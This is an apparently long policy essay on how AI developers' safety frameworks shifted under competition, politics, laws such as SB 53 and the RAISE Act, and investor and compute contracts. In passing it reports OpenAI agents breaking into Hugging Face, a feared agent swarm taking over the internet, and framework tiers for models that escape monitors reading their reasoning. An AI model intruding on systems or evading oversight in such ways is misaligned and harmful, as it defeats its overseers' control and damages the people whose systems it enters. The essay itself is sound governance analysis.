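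Anthropic had also reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior people leading its work to make models more capable.

Commenters on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) debated how much of a sacrifice the pause was. One suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks refining them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false public claim would be risky because an employee could expose it. A third counted the reassignment of staff as a further sacrifice, but added that OpenAI had been forced to slow down by about as much that autumn.

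A company that pauses loses ground only if its rivals keep going. OpenAI's two known pauses, two weeks without reinforcement learning in the summer and the halt from 20 September to 1 October, add up to about three and a half weeks. They affected different kinds of work from Anthropic's delay, so subtracting one from the other would not give the lead that Anthropic lost. Still, Anthropic probably lost less ground than its six-week delay alone would suggest.

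The waiting period is also much shorter than the one Amodei wanted for the industry. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei proposed perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies could use a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will begin with 14 days. A company that expects its rivals to continue has good reason to choose a shorter wait for itself than it would accept under a law that bound everyone, as the payoff table predicts.

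Doubts about Anthropic's wider strategy remained after the announcement. Earlier in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, demanding a ban on using AI to build more capable successors. According to Nolan, several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and some argued that it had pushed the whole industry closer to building AI this way. Investors were less troubled, and the shares rose about 7% after Amodei announced the delay.

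Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay later the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The quick response again fits a race to the top in public statements, but they proposed future rules rather than a matching delay. It would be harder for any developer to hold back a model while a rival was already selling a comparable one. Anthropic did not face that situation with Mythos because, by Amodei's account, it was months ahead when it decided to wait.

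## What did the political turn of 2025 change?

A careful developer is at less of a disadvantage to its rivals if a law holds them all to the same standard. In 2025 such a law became less likely in the United States, where President Trump's new administration put winning the AI race ahead of safety. OpenAI loosened parts of its framework that April, and Anthropic later cited politics as one reason for rewriting the RSP. But other developers published or tightened frameworks in the same months.

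### From safety to competitiveness

On 23 January, three days after taking office, Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to review everything that agencies had done under President Biden's AI order of October 2023, and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with this policy. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days. These instructions were for government agencies, not AI developers.

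On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (speech reproduced in The Spectator's *Read*). The administration's priorities included avoiding excessive regulation and removing ideological bias from AI, according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not. Vance did say that not all concerns about safety would "go out the window", as quoted in Hodges's *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025).

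Three days after the speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers said the institute would focus on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, not on "bias or freedom of speech". eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called this a significant departure from the original mandate, although the minister in charge, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change". In a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a government speaker warned on 24 February that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

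On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. But the department also said that CAISI would make voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluate models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

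Republicans in Congress meanwhile tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban from Trump's tax bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the ban had been the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies.

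The administration published its AI Action Plan later that month. The plan made a milder attempt to restrain the states. It would direct federal AI funding away from states with "burdensome" rules but leave them free to pass "prudent laws" (quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*). The administration also told the federal standards agency, NIST, to delete references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on managing AI risk, but it backed government evaluations of frontier models for national security risks. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) singles out the section on these evaluations for praise.

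The administration opposed both heavy regulation and work on misinformation or bias, but it still wanted to know whether models could help people build weapons or attack computer networks. Safety frameworks mostly cover weapons and cyberattacks, so the political turn threatened them less than the speeches suggest.

### Three ways politics could reach a framework

A company may write strict rules partly to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. If the threat of legislation fades, the company has less reason to keep those rules. It may also accept expensive rules in the hope that a law will soon impose the same cost on its rivals. A company may also want to please the government, or at least not offend it, because it is a large customer. According to IAPP, the Action Plan called for procurement standards under which AI sold to the government must reflect "truth rather than social engineering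 agendas".

**What each political motive predicts**

| Motive | Expected changes from early 2025 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Less fear of regulation | Weaker rules on every subject, especially costly ones | New or stricter voluntary rules |
| Less hope that rivals will be bound | The most expensive safeguards dropped or tied to what rivals do; affordable ones kept | New, expensive promises that apply whatever rivals do |
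| Wish to please the government | Loss of subjects such as misinformation and bias; weapons and cyberattacks kept | New rules on the unwelcome subjects, or open support for state AI laws |

The Senate vote left states free to regulate AI, so a company that had relaxed its rules in the spring because it expected no legislation had reason to reconsider in July.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is the most direct test, because it had a detailed framework from December 2023 and replaced it less than twelve weeks after Trump's order.

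**Selected changes in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework**

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | High level for a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | No longer covered | Looser |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High level if a model helps an expert develop a new threat, or someone with basic training create any threat | High level only for helping people with a basic technical background create known threats; new threats count at the Critical level if highly dangerous | Looser |
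| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked with biological and chemical weapons | Research category, with US government consultation | Looser |
| Cyberattacks | Critical level if a model can exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Critical level if it can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Stricter |

Of all the changes, OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework best fits a wish to please the government. In the earlier version, OpenAI had warned that a model at the High level for persuasion "could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes". By April 2025, work on such dangers was easy to portray as censorship.

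The timing is consistent with political influence but doesn't prove it. On 7 February, four days before Vance's speech, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) still listed persuasion. OpenAI promised that the coming revision would refine "risk thresholds, mitigation strategies, and more", but did not mention dropping a category. In a footnote to the April text, OpenAI credits Meta's framework, published that February, as a partial source for its five criteria for tracking a risk. OpenAI therefore probably settled those criteria, which it used to exclude persuasion, after the administration had made its views known. But the footnote also suggests that OpenAI may simply have borrowed a narrower idea of catastrophe from a competitor.

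Other changes suggest that OpenAI narrowed its framework generally. The administration had no evident objection to work on nuclear weapons, and CAISI later named biosecurity among the subjects it would test, yet OpenAI loosened its rules on both. OpenAI also justified its decision on persuasion partly by citing its support for state legislation in Florida and California on content provenance (records of where digital content came from). A company anxious not to offend the administration would have had little reason to publicize that support. Politics may have made persuasion easier to drop, but the evidence better supports the new criteria as the explanation.

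The new wording on cyberattacks made the Critical level easier to reach, so fear of regulation doesn't explain the change. Under the older wording, OpenAI could have argued in 2026 that Astra fell short of the Critical level because it could not find flaws in all software.

In the April version of its framework, OpenAI dropped the commitment to "government access" that Zhu noticed in the older text, but added a role for the US government in giving feedback on which risks to track. Cooperation also continued outside the framework. In its February update, OpenAI said that the American and British institutes had tested its o1 model, and in June 2026 it still cited voluntary agreements with both. But because the framework no longer included the commitment, OpenAI could end that access without amending it.

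The political turn can't have been the origin of competitor clauses, because Anthropic had already widened its own in October 2024, before Trump's election. OpenAI linked its revision to a "growing number of labs" and did not mention politics, though its competitor clause is what one would expect from a company that had lost hope that a law would bind its rivals.

### Developers that kept or tightened their rules

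Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of Vance's speech, fulfilling a pledge they had made in Seoul. The threat of US regulation was receding by then, which suggests that holding off regulation was not their only motive. But a voluntary framework also gives a company an argument against binding laws, so Microsoft and Meta may have seen no conflict between publishing frameworks and wanting a ban on state laws.

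Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes in March 2025 and applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May, although it narrowed the threats those safeguards had to cover. It could also stay on good terms with governments without changing its RSP. On the day the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and Amodei said the company would keep working with the institute on evaluations.

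Google DeepMind provides the clearest evidence that developers were not generally trying to please the administration. It added its threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, two months after the administration told NIST to delete misinformation from its guidance. Manipulation is a broader subject than misinformation, so the addition was not a great political risk. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions within five months, which should not have happened if politics was the main influence on what frameworks covered.

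The explanation that developers lost hope of regulation binding their rivals has better support, although the evidence comes mainly from one company and dates from more than a year after Trump's order. When Anthropic announced RSP 3.0, it listed "an anti-regulatory political climate" among three conditions that made the old policy hard to sustain. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it said had come at "reasonable costs", but stopped promising to adopt the far more expensive ones on its own. A general loss of fear of regulation would have given it a reason to relax both, so politics mattered here mainly because Anthropic feared falling behind.

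### The return of safety in 2026

The political mood changed again in 2026, when politicians and companies began calling for safety. If politics had loosened the frameworks, this change should have tightened them.

Companies' positions on legislation changed first, before that summer's incidents. On 3 June, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda backing safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. It also wanted Congress to have CAISI test the most capable models. In 2024, OpenAI had lobbied California's governor to veto SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and incident reports, according to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*.

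Anthropic went further the same month, proposing tests modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, with the government able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts this with OpenAI's plan, under which evaluators could not block a release. Anthropic's proposal is consistent with its explanation in February that it had given up a promise because there was no common rule, since a company with that reason should want such a rule.

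The Hugging Face break-in in July cannot explain either proposal. State laws better explain OpenAI's, because a company that expects several state laws may prefer a single national one, even if it once hoped for none. OpenAI wanted to reduce "fragmentation" and supported a federal law that would replace state laws on the same risks. On 15 July, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, described this approach as "reverse federalism", in which states agree on safeguards first and Washington follows (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

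The summer's incidents and test results then changed what companies did. OpenAI promised in August to revise its framework. It cited the break-in, Astra and rapid progress in its own research, and gave no political reason.

They also strengthened OpenAI's support for legislation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) called on Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned. He also endorsed four more California bills, including one to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks and another to require screening by companies that make synthetic genes. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four, and Lehane attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities". He also proposed requiring developers to notify any organisation whose systems their models broke into and materially accessed.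 The rule would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

Amodei gave similar reasons that month for slowing down. He had once thought a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that behaved just as badly but were more capable could take over "the entire internet" with a network of hijacked computers.

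The White House agreement came at the end of September, after OpenAI had changed its monitoring and both companies had promised to admit outside evaluators. The incidents and test results prompted these changes, although politics had shifted companies' positions on legislation before the incidents did.

The frameworks barely tightened. OpenAI had not listed its promised new version by early November, and Anthropic has not restored its commitment to pause. Anthropic's political explanation could still be right, because the White House agreement was voluntary and did not require its rivals to adopt the safeguards Anthropic had once promised.

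It may also be too soon to expect revised frameworks. In 2025, OpenAI published a revision nearly ten weeks after announcing that it was working on one. By early December 2026, about as much time had passed since the White House agreement.

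## Do summits and laws prompt revisions?

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU), gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. The agreement was voluntary, but several companies published just before the deadline. Laws in Europe, California and New York now require much of what the companies promised.

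### The Seoul deadline

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) is an archive copy of the pledge. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. If it could not keep risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each company also promised to publish its reasons if it later changed its approach.

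Four more companies signed after the summit. The UK government added new signatories to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

**What the twenty signatories had published by about March 2025**

| Company | Date | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | September 2023 to May 2024 | First frameworks |
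| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Second version |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere | February 2025 | First frameworks |
| xAI | 20 February 2025 (date in the file name) | Draft |
| G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia | By March 2025 | First frameworks |
| IBM | By March 2025 | Summary of existing practices |
| Samsung | By March 2025 | Framework for AI that runs on devices |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None | No framework |

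According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by the deadline, including ten of the original sixteen. At least five of the twelve frameworks appeared in February 2025, which is hard to explain without the deadline. METR still counted the same twelve in December, so the companies that missed the deadline apparently felt little pressure to catch up afterward.

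The deadline had less effect on companies that already had a framework. Google DeepMind issued its second version that month. OpenAI published an update on its commitments on 7 February but kept its 2023 framework until April. Anthropic had rewritten the RSP in October and made no further change until the end of March.

Some companies met the deadline with frameworks that left out part of what they had promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in only seven. xAI's draft described benchmarks that "could be used" to measure danger. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the Midas Project, which tracked the pledge, concluded that most of the sixteen original signatories had not kept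 every part of it. It named Meta and xAI, which had published documents, and Mistral, which had not.

The Seoul text also has no exception like Google DeepMind's for precautions that rivals do not take. The deadline therefore determined when companies published, but the companies chose how much to promise.

### What the laws require

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. METR quotes a measure that requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. A framework that covers only capabilities a company's models already have would therefore not comply.

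California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from models used inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year. But the law lets the developer choose the thresholds and safeguards, so a company could comply with a fairly undemanding framework.

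The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers nearly the same subjects as California's law, but it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

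The effect of this legal language is easiest to see in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote for regulators.

**Legal requirements and matching text in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework**

| Law or code | Requirement | OpenAI's text |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Tiers based on capabilities, with the option of "risk estimates, and/or other suitable metrics" | Tiers for cyberattacks that use "risk estimates and other suitable metrics" |
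| SB 53 | Cover internal use, including models "circumventing oversight mechanisms" | Covers some internal models for risks from "circumventing oversight mechanisms" |
| SB 53 | Publish and justify material changes within 30 days | Changelog with justifications within 30 days |
| RAISE Act, modelled on SB 53 | Cover risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | Covers risks of "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in damage or losses |

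So many matches cannot plausibly be a coincidence. There is no evidence yet that New York's law has had a similar effect. OpenAI names only the Californian and European rules as examples of what its document is for. A framework that covers California's ten subjects also already covers New York's, though not necessarily in enough detail.

### A second document for the regulator

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document in response to the laws. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, and was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, almost five months after the law took effect. It is unclear which document OpenAI relied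 on in the meantime.

Neither company gave up control of its main framework. Anthropic said the RSP would still set out what it considered best practice, even where that differed from the law. In a footnote to version 3.0, it declined to adopt any statutory definition of catastrophic risk. The RSP mainly concerns harms large enough to threaten human existence or destabilise global systems, whereas the legal definitions start at harm to 50 people.

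OpenAI likewise called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, but different people maintain the Frontier Governance Framework. The legal department oversees updates to that document and decides which are necessary. OpenAI also promises to assess it at least once a year, taking account of changes in law, model capabilities and industry practice. The company could therefore respond to a new legal duty without changing the Preparedness Framework.

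Other developers seem to have responded to the same deadlines. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also says the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

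### Old thresholds in a new form

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adopts the legal definition of a catastrophe, which sets far lower figures than the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that define severe harm in its Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI did not lower the level of ability at which it would respond to biological and chemical weapons risks. The second and third tiers for these weapons in the Frontier Governance Framework repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels almost word for word.

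This is partly because legislators started from the companies' own documents. New York's legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. A law based on existing practices will mostly change the companies that don't yet follow them.

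The rules did make OpenAI write about some new subjects. It covered manipulation again and set out three tiers for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A model reaches the second tier if it broadly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably escape detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. The Preparedness Framework tracks only self-improvement in this area. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement, but outsiders can compare them with its test results.

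European rules may also have affected Google DeepMind's main framework. In August 2025, METR (2025) published an example framework with four main risk categories: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code and OpenAI use the same categories. Google DeepMind's February version covered all of them except manipulation, which the company added in September. It attributed the addition to its own research, but the Code may also have contributed. If it did, this is the best example of a legal text leading a developer to add a new risk to its main framework.

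The risk reports in RSP 3.0 are harder to attribute. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal models every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. GovAI thinks the information in Anthropic's reports is broadly consistent with what California law and the Code call for. Having to do much of this work anyway would have made the reports easier to promise. But Anthropic publishes its reports and includes its reasons for going ahead despite the risks, which SB 53 does not require. It had also found an earlier report of this kind useful before the law existed.

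### Do legal duties lead companies to promise less?

A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks its reputation. If the law requires the company to follow the framework containing that promise, it may also be fined. New York treats a company's failure to comply with its own framework as a violation, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise as little as possible.

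The separate documents give this objection some support. OpenAI describes its second document as a way to meet "baseline legal requirements" and keeps the practices that go beyond those requirements in the Preparedness Framework. The second document also omits the promise to halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. If a court treats only the second document as the legally required framework, OpenAI could break that promise without violating its legal duty to follow the required framework.

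Anthropic's two documents have also diverged. Its compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons. Two months after publishing it, Anthropic issued RSP 3.0. According to GovAI, this version no longer covered radiological or nuclear risks or mentioned cyber operations. The compliance framework's coverage may have made these subjects easier to drop from the RSP. Another reason, GovAI suggests, is that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the RSP is meant for.

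Using a separate document still leaves some legal risk. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company that knowingly misdescribed its practices in a voluntary policy could therefore violate the law, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

There is little evidence that fear of liability made companies weaken their main frameworks. Karnofsky was pushing for the new RSP by February 2025, almost eleven months before SB 53 took effect. In its announcement a year later, Anthropic did not mention legal exposure and counted the new laws among the RSP's successes. A company might not admit to such a motive, but competition explains well enough why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Other developers' exceptions for competition also predate the law.

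xAI's vague wording is older than the law as well. The company wrote in February 2025 that benchmarks "could be used", and in August it described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Such language is convenient for a company with a legal duty to follow its framework, but xAI chose it before it had that duty.

The fines are also small. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a $3 million fine is 0.6% of that. Delaying a model would cost the largest developers far more than a single fine, so the fine alone gives them little reason to keep a promise or to avoid making one. Investigations and bad publicity probably worry them more.

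OpenAI's legal document is firmer than its voluntary one in that it has no competitor clause. OpenAI writes that it will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, although OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The clause's absence suggests that OpenAI was not simply trying to promise regulators as little as possible.

The laws have been less successful at making promises last. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that SB 53 would ensure companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Less than ten weeks later, it openly gave up its commitment to pause. The law would have allowed this change even in a legally required framework, if Anthropic met the 30-day rule.

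### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, which makes it closer to the Seoul pledge than to a statute. Amodei says it advocates steps like the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had already promised. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

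By early December, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced a revised framework in response. The December deadline gives them little reason to revise, since a company can hire an auditor without changing its framework. The standards due in January are more likely to affect the frameworks, particularly if they specify who must approve a release or what an auditor may see.

New York's deadline falls in the same weeks. Large developers must register with the state by 1 January, and on 17 November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). If companies revise their frameworks that month, the date alone will not show whether they were responding to New York or to the White House. A promise to report incidents within 72 hours would suggest New York, while new rules for auditors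 would suggest the accord.

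## What influence do investors, owners and compute suppliers have?

New York's maximum fine of $3 million is very small compared with what the leading developers raise and owe. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that by November 2026 Anthropic had committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing power. Investors and suppliers that provide money or computing power on this scale could influence a safety framework in several ways.

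Shareholders could use their votes, since they elect directors and Anthropic's board approves each new version of the RSP. Investors and compute suppliers could also put conditions in their contracts, for instance by releasing money only once the developer reaches a revenue target. A developer that needs another funding round, or rents computers it cannot easily replace, also has reason to keep its investors and suppliers content. Its leaders may drop an expensive rule because they expect investors to dislike it, even if no investor has mentioned it.

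No public document or testimony shows an investor, owner or supplier asking for a change to the text of any safety framework. But votes and contracts are often private, and developers leave almost no trace when they act on what they expect these parties to want. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic published many of its contracts when it filed to sell shares in October 2026, but blacked out large parts of them.

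### OpenAI, Microsoft and the restructuring

OpenAI published its second Preparedness Framework two weeks after announcing a funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese group SoftBank. The investment could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure its commercial arm by the end of 2025. OpenAI therefore badly needed its investors' goodwill when it dropped persuasion from its framework and added the competitor clause, but neither change helped it restructure.

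OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Microsoft held about 27% of it, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% and kept the power to appoint the directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the plan after OpenAI agreed to several conditions. These include requiring the directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, on matters of safety and security, and letting a committee of the Foundation stop the release of a model.

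Microsoft's influence came mainly through contracts. It had given up its non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue once a panel of independent experts verified that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

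Microsoft thus had outside protection against OpenAI declaring too early that it had crossed a threshold. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI itself judges whether a model is High or Critical, so the public has no similar protection if OpenAI makes that declaration too late.

OpenAI did not amend its framework when it restructured, and the April 2025 version was still in force when it released Astra almost a year later. The new owners had time to ask for looser rules if they wanted them. They may also have discouraged stricter rules, which would not have produced an amendment.

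OpenAI has since been preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that co-founder Greg Brockman was building a leadership team that he hoped would take the company past Anthropic in sales to businesses, while several senior executives and safety leaders left. This suggests that OpenAI's commercial ambitions were growing during the months when it was also meant to be rewriting its framework. The article does not show that the planned share sale delayed the rewrite or affected its content.

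### Anthropic's suppliers and owners

Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders and lenders (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). After the share sale, Amazon is expected to hold 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*). *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes some of the earlier investments. Anthropic also has leases from the chip company Broadcom (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*).

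**Anthropic's main compute suppliers, October and November 2026**

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | Other ties |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 13.7% stake; option to buy $10 billion of shares; $30 billion of funding that Google can tie to revenue targets |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, through April 2036 | 14.7% stake; $18 billion invested; funding tied to computing capacity |
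| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | One of Anthropic's largest customers |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in leases | Up to $42 billion in notes that stand in for rent |

Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments differ because they cover different things. Three published totals are up to $567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), $750 billion (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*) and roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

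Anthropic also sells through the large cloud companies, whose marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. A cloud company in a dispute with Anthropic could therefore hurt Anthropic's sales as well as its supply of computers, although the cloud company would hurt its own business too.

The suppliers have different interests in a safety policy. Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic holding in one quarter, so it has reason to want fast growth and to fear an accident. Google has a similar stake, but it also develops rival models and might win customers if Anthropic slowed down.

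Of the known contract terms, Google's revenue targets for Anthropic have the clearest bearing on safety. If Anthropic held back a model for several months, it would earn less in that period and might reach a target late. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how much a delay would matter. The targets would also put pressure on release dates, whatever Anthropic's safety framework said, and Anthropic could respond by interpreting a rule narrowly instead of amending it.

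Broadcom's notes also make lost time expensive for Anthropic. Each quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the debt instead of collecting it in cash. The rate is normally 9% a year, so $10 billion of notes would grow to about $15.6 billion in five years. It rises to 13% for notes issued during a "Breach Period" under the contract. The agreement took effect on 31 March 2026, five weeks after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

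### Why fixed bills make delay costly

In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic about $9 billion, or 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue, according to Zinner. Anthropic had committed to much of that capacity in advance. If a delayed release had reduced revenue by 10%, or $1.6 billion, and the computing bill had stayed the same, the amount left after paying the bill would have fallen by 22%, from $7.3 billion to $5.7 billion. If the bill had fallen in line with revenue, that amount would have fallen by only 10%.

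Minimum payments protect the suppliers from much of this loss, because Anthropic owes them the money whether or not it uses the computers. The suppliers therefore have less reason to object to a pause than Anthropic has to avoid one. The protection is incomplete because, as Sean points out, Anthropic pays only as suppliers deliver the capacity.

A very long pause could cause worse trouble. In the risk factors section of its October filing, Anthropic warned investors that failing to meet some obligations could put it in default on others. It might then have to repay debts early and could lose access to computing infrastructure, Mills reports. The old RSP could have required a pause of years at the next level of safeguards, if Karnofsky's estimate of the work involved was right. A company with these contracts would struggle to survive such a pause unless its existing models kept earning enough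 to pay the bills.

Anthropic signed some of its largest contracts after it changed the RSP, but it already depended heavily on investors' money. In the first half of 2025, while Karnofsky was working on the new policy, Anthropic's computing cost about twice its revenue. Even if investors asked for nothing, Anthropic's leaders could have noticed that a promise to stop might make the next funding round harder.

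By October 2026 Anthropic was in a much stronger financial position. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and had positive cash flow in the first half of the year. That would have covered a delay of a few months. The money also helps explain how Anthropic could afford to postpone training in November, although the summer's incidents and the speed of its own research also gave it reasons to do so.

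### Who controls Anthropic

Investors had limited voting power over Anthropic even before the share sale. The board had seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, investors with voting preferred shares elected one director, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled the other four seats, one of which was vacant. The investors' director could not have passed or defeated an amendment to the RSP alone.

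Earlier versions of Anthropic's charter gave the investors' director more power. Certain decisions needed either that director's approval or the approval of 61% of the whole board, which on a board of seven means five directors, one more than the trust elects. A private agreement listed the decisions, and loops does not say whether they included safety policy. This rule is the closest known thing to an investor veto at Anthropic, but the charter no longer included it by October 2026.

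For the share sale, Anthropic created a structure that leaves outside shareholders with very little power. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes four groups of shareholders with different rights, besides the employees:

- The public buys ordinary shares, which together carry at most 49.9% of the general vote.
- The seven co-founders jointly hold one share that carries 50.1%.
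- The trust holds one share that lets it elect a majority of the board.
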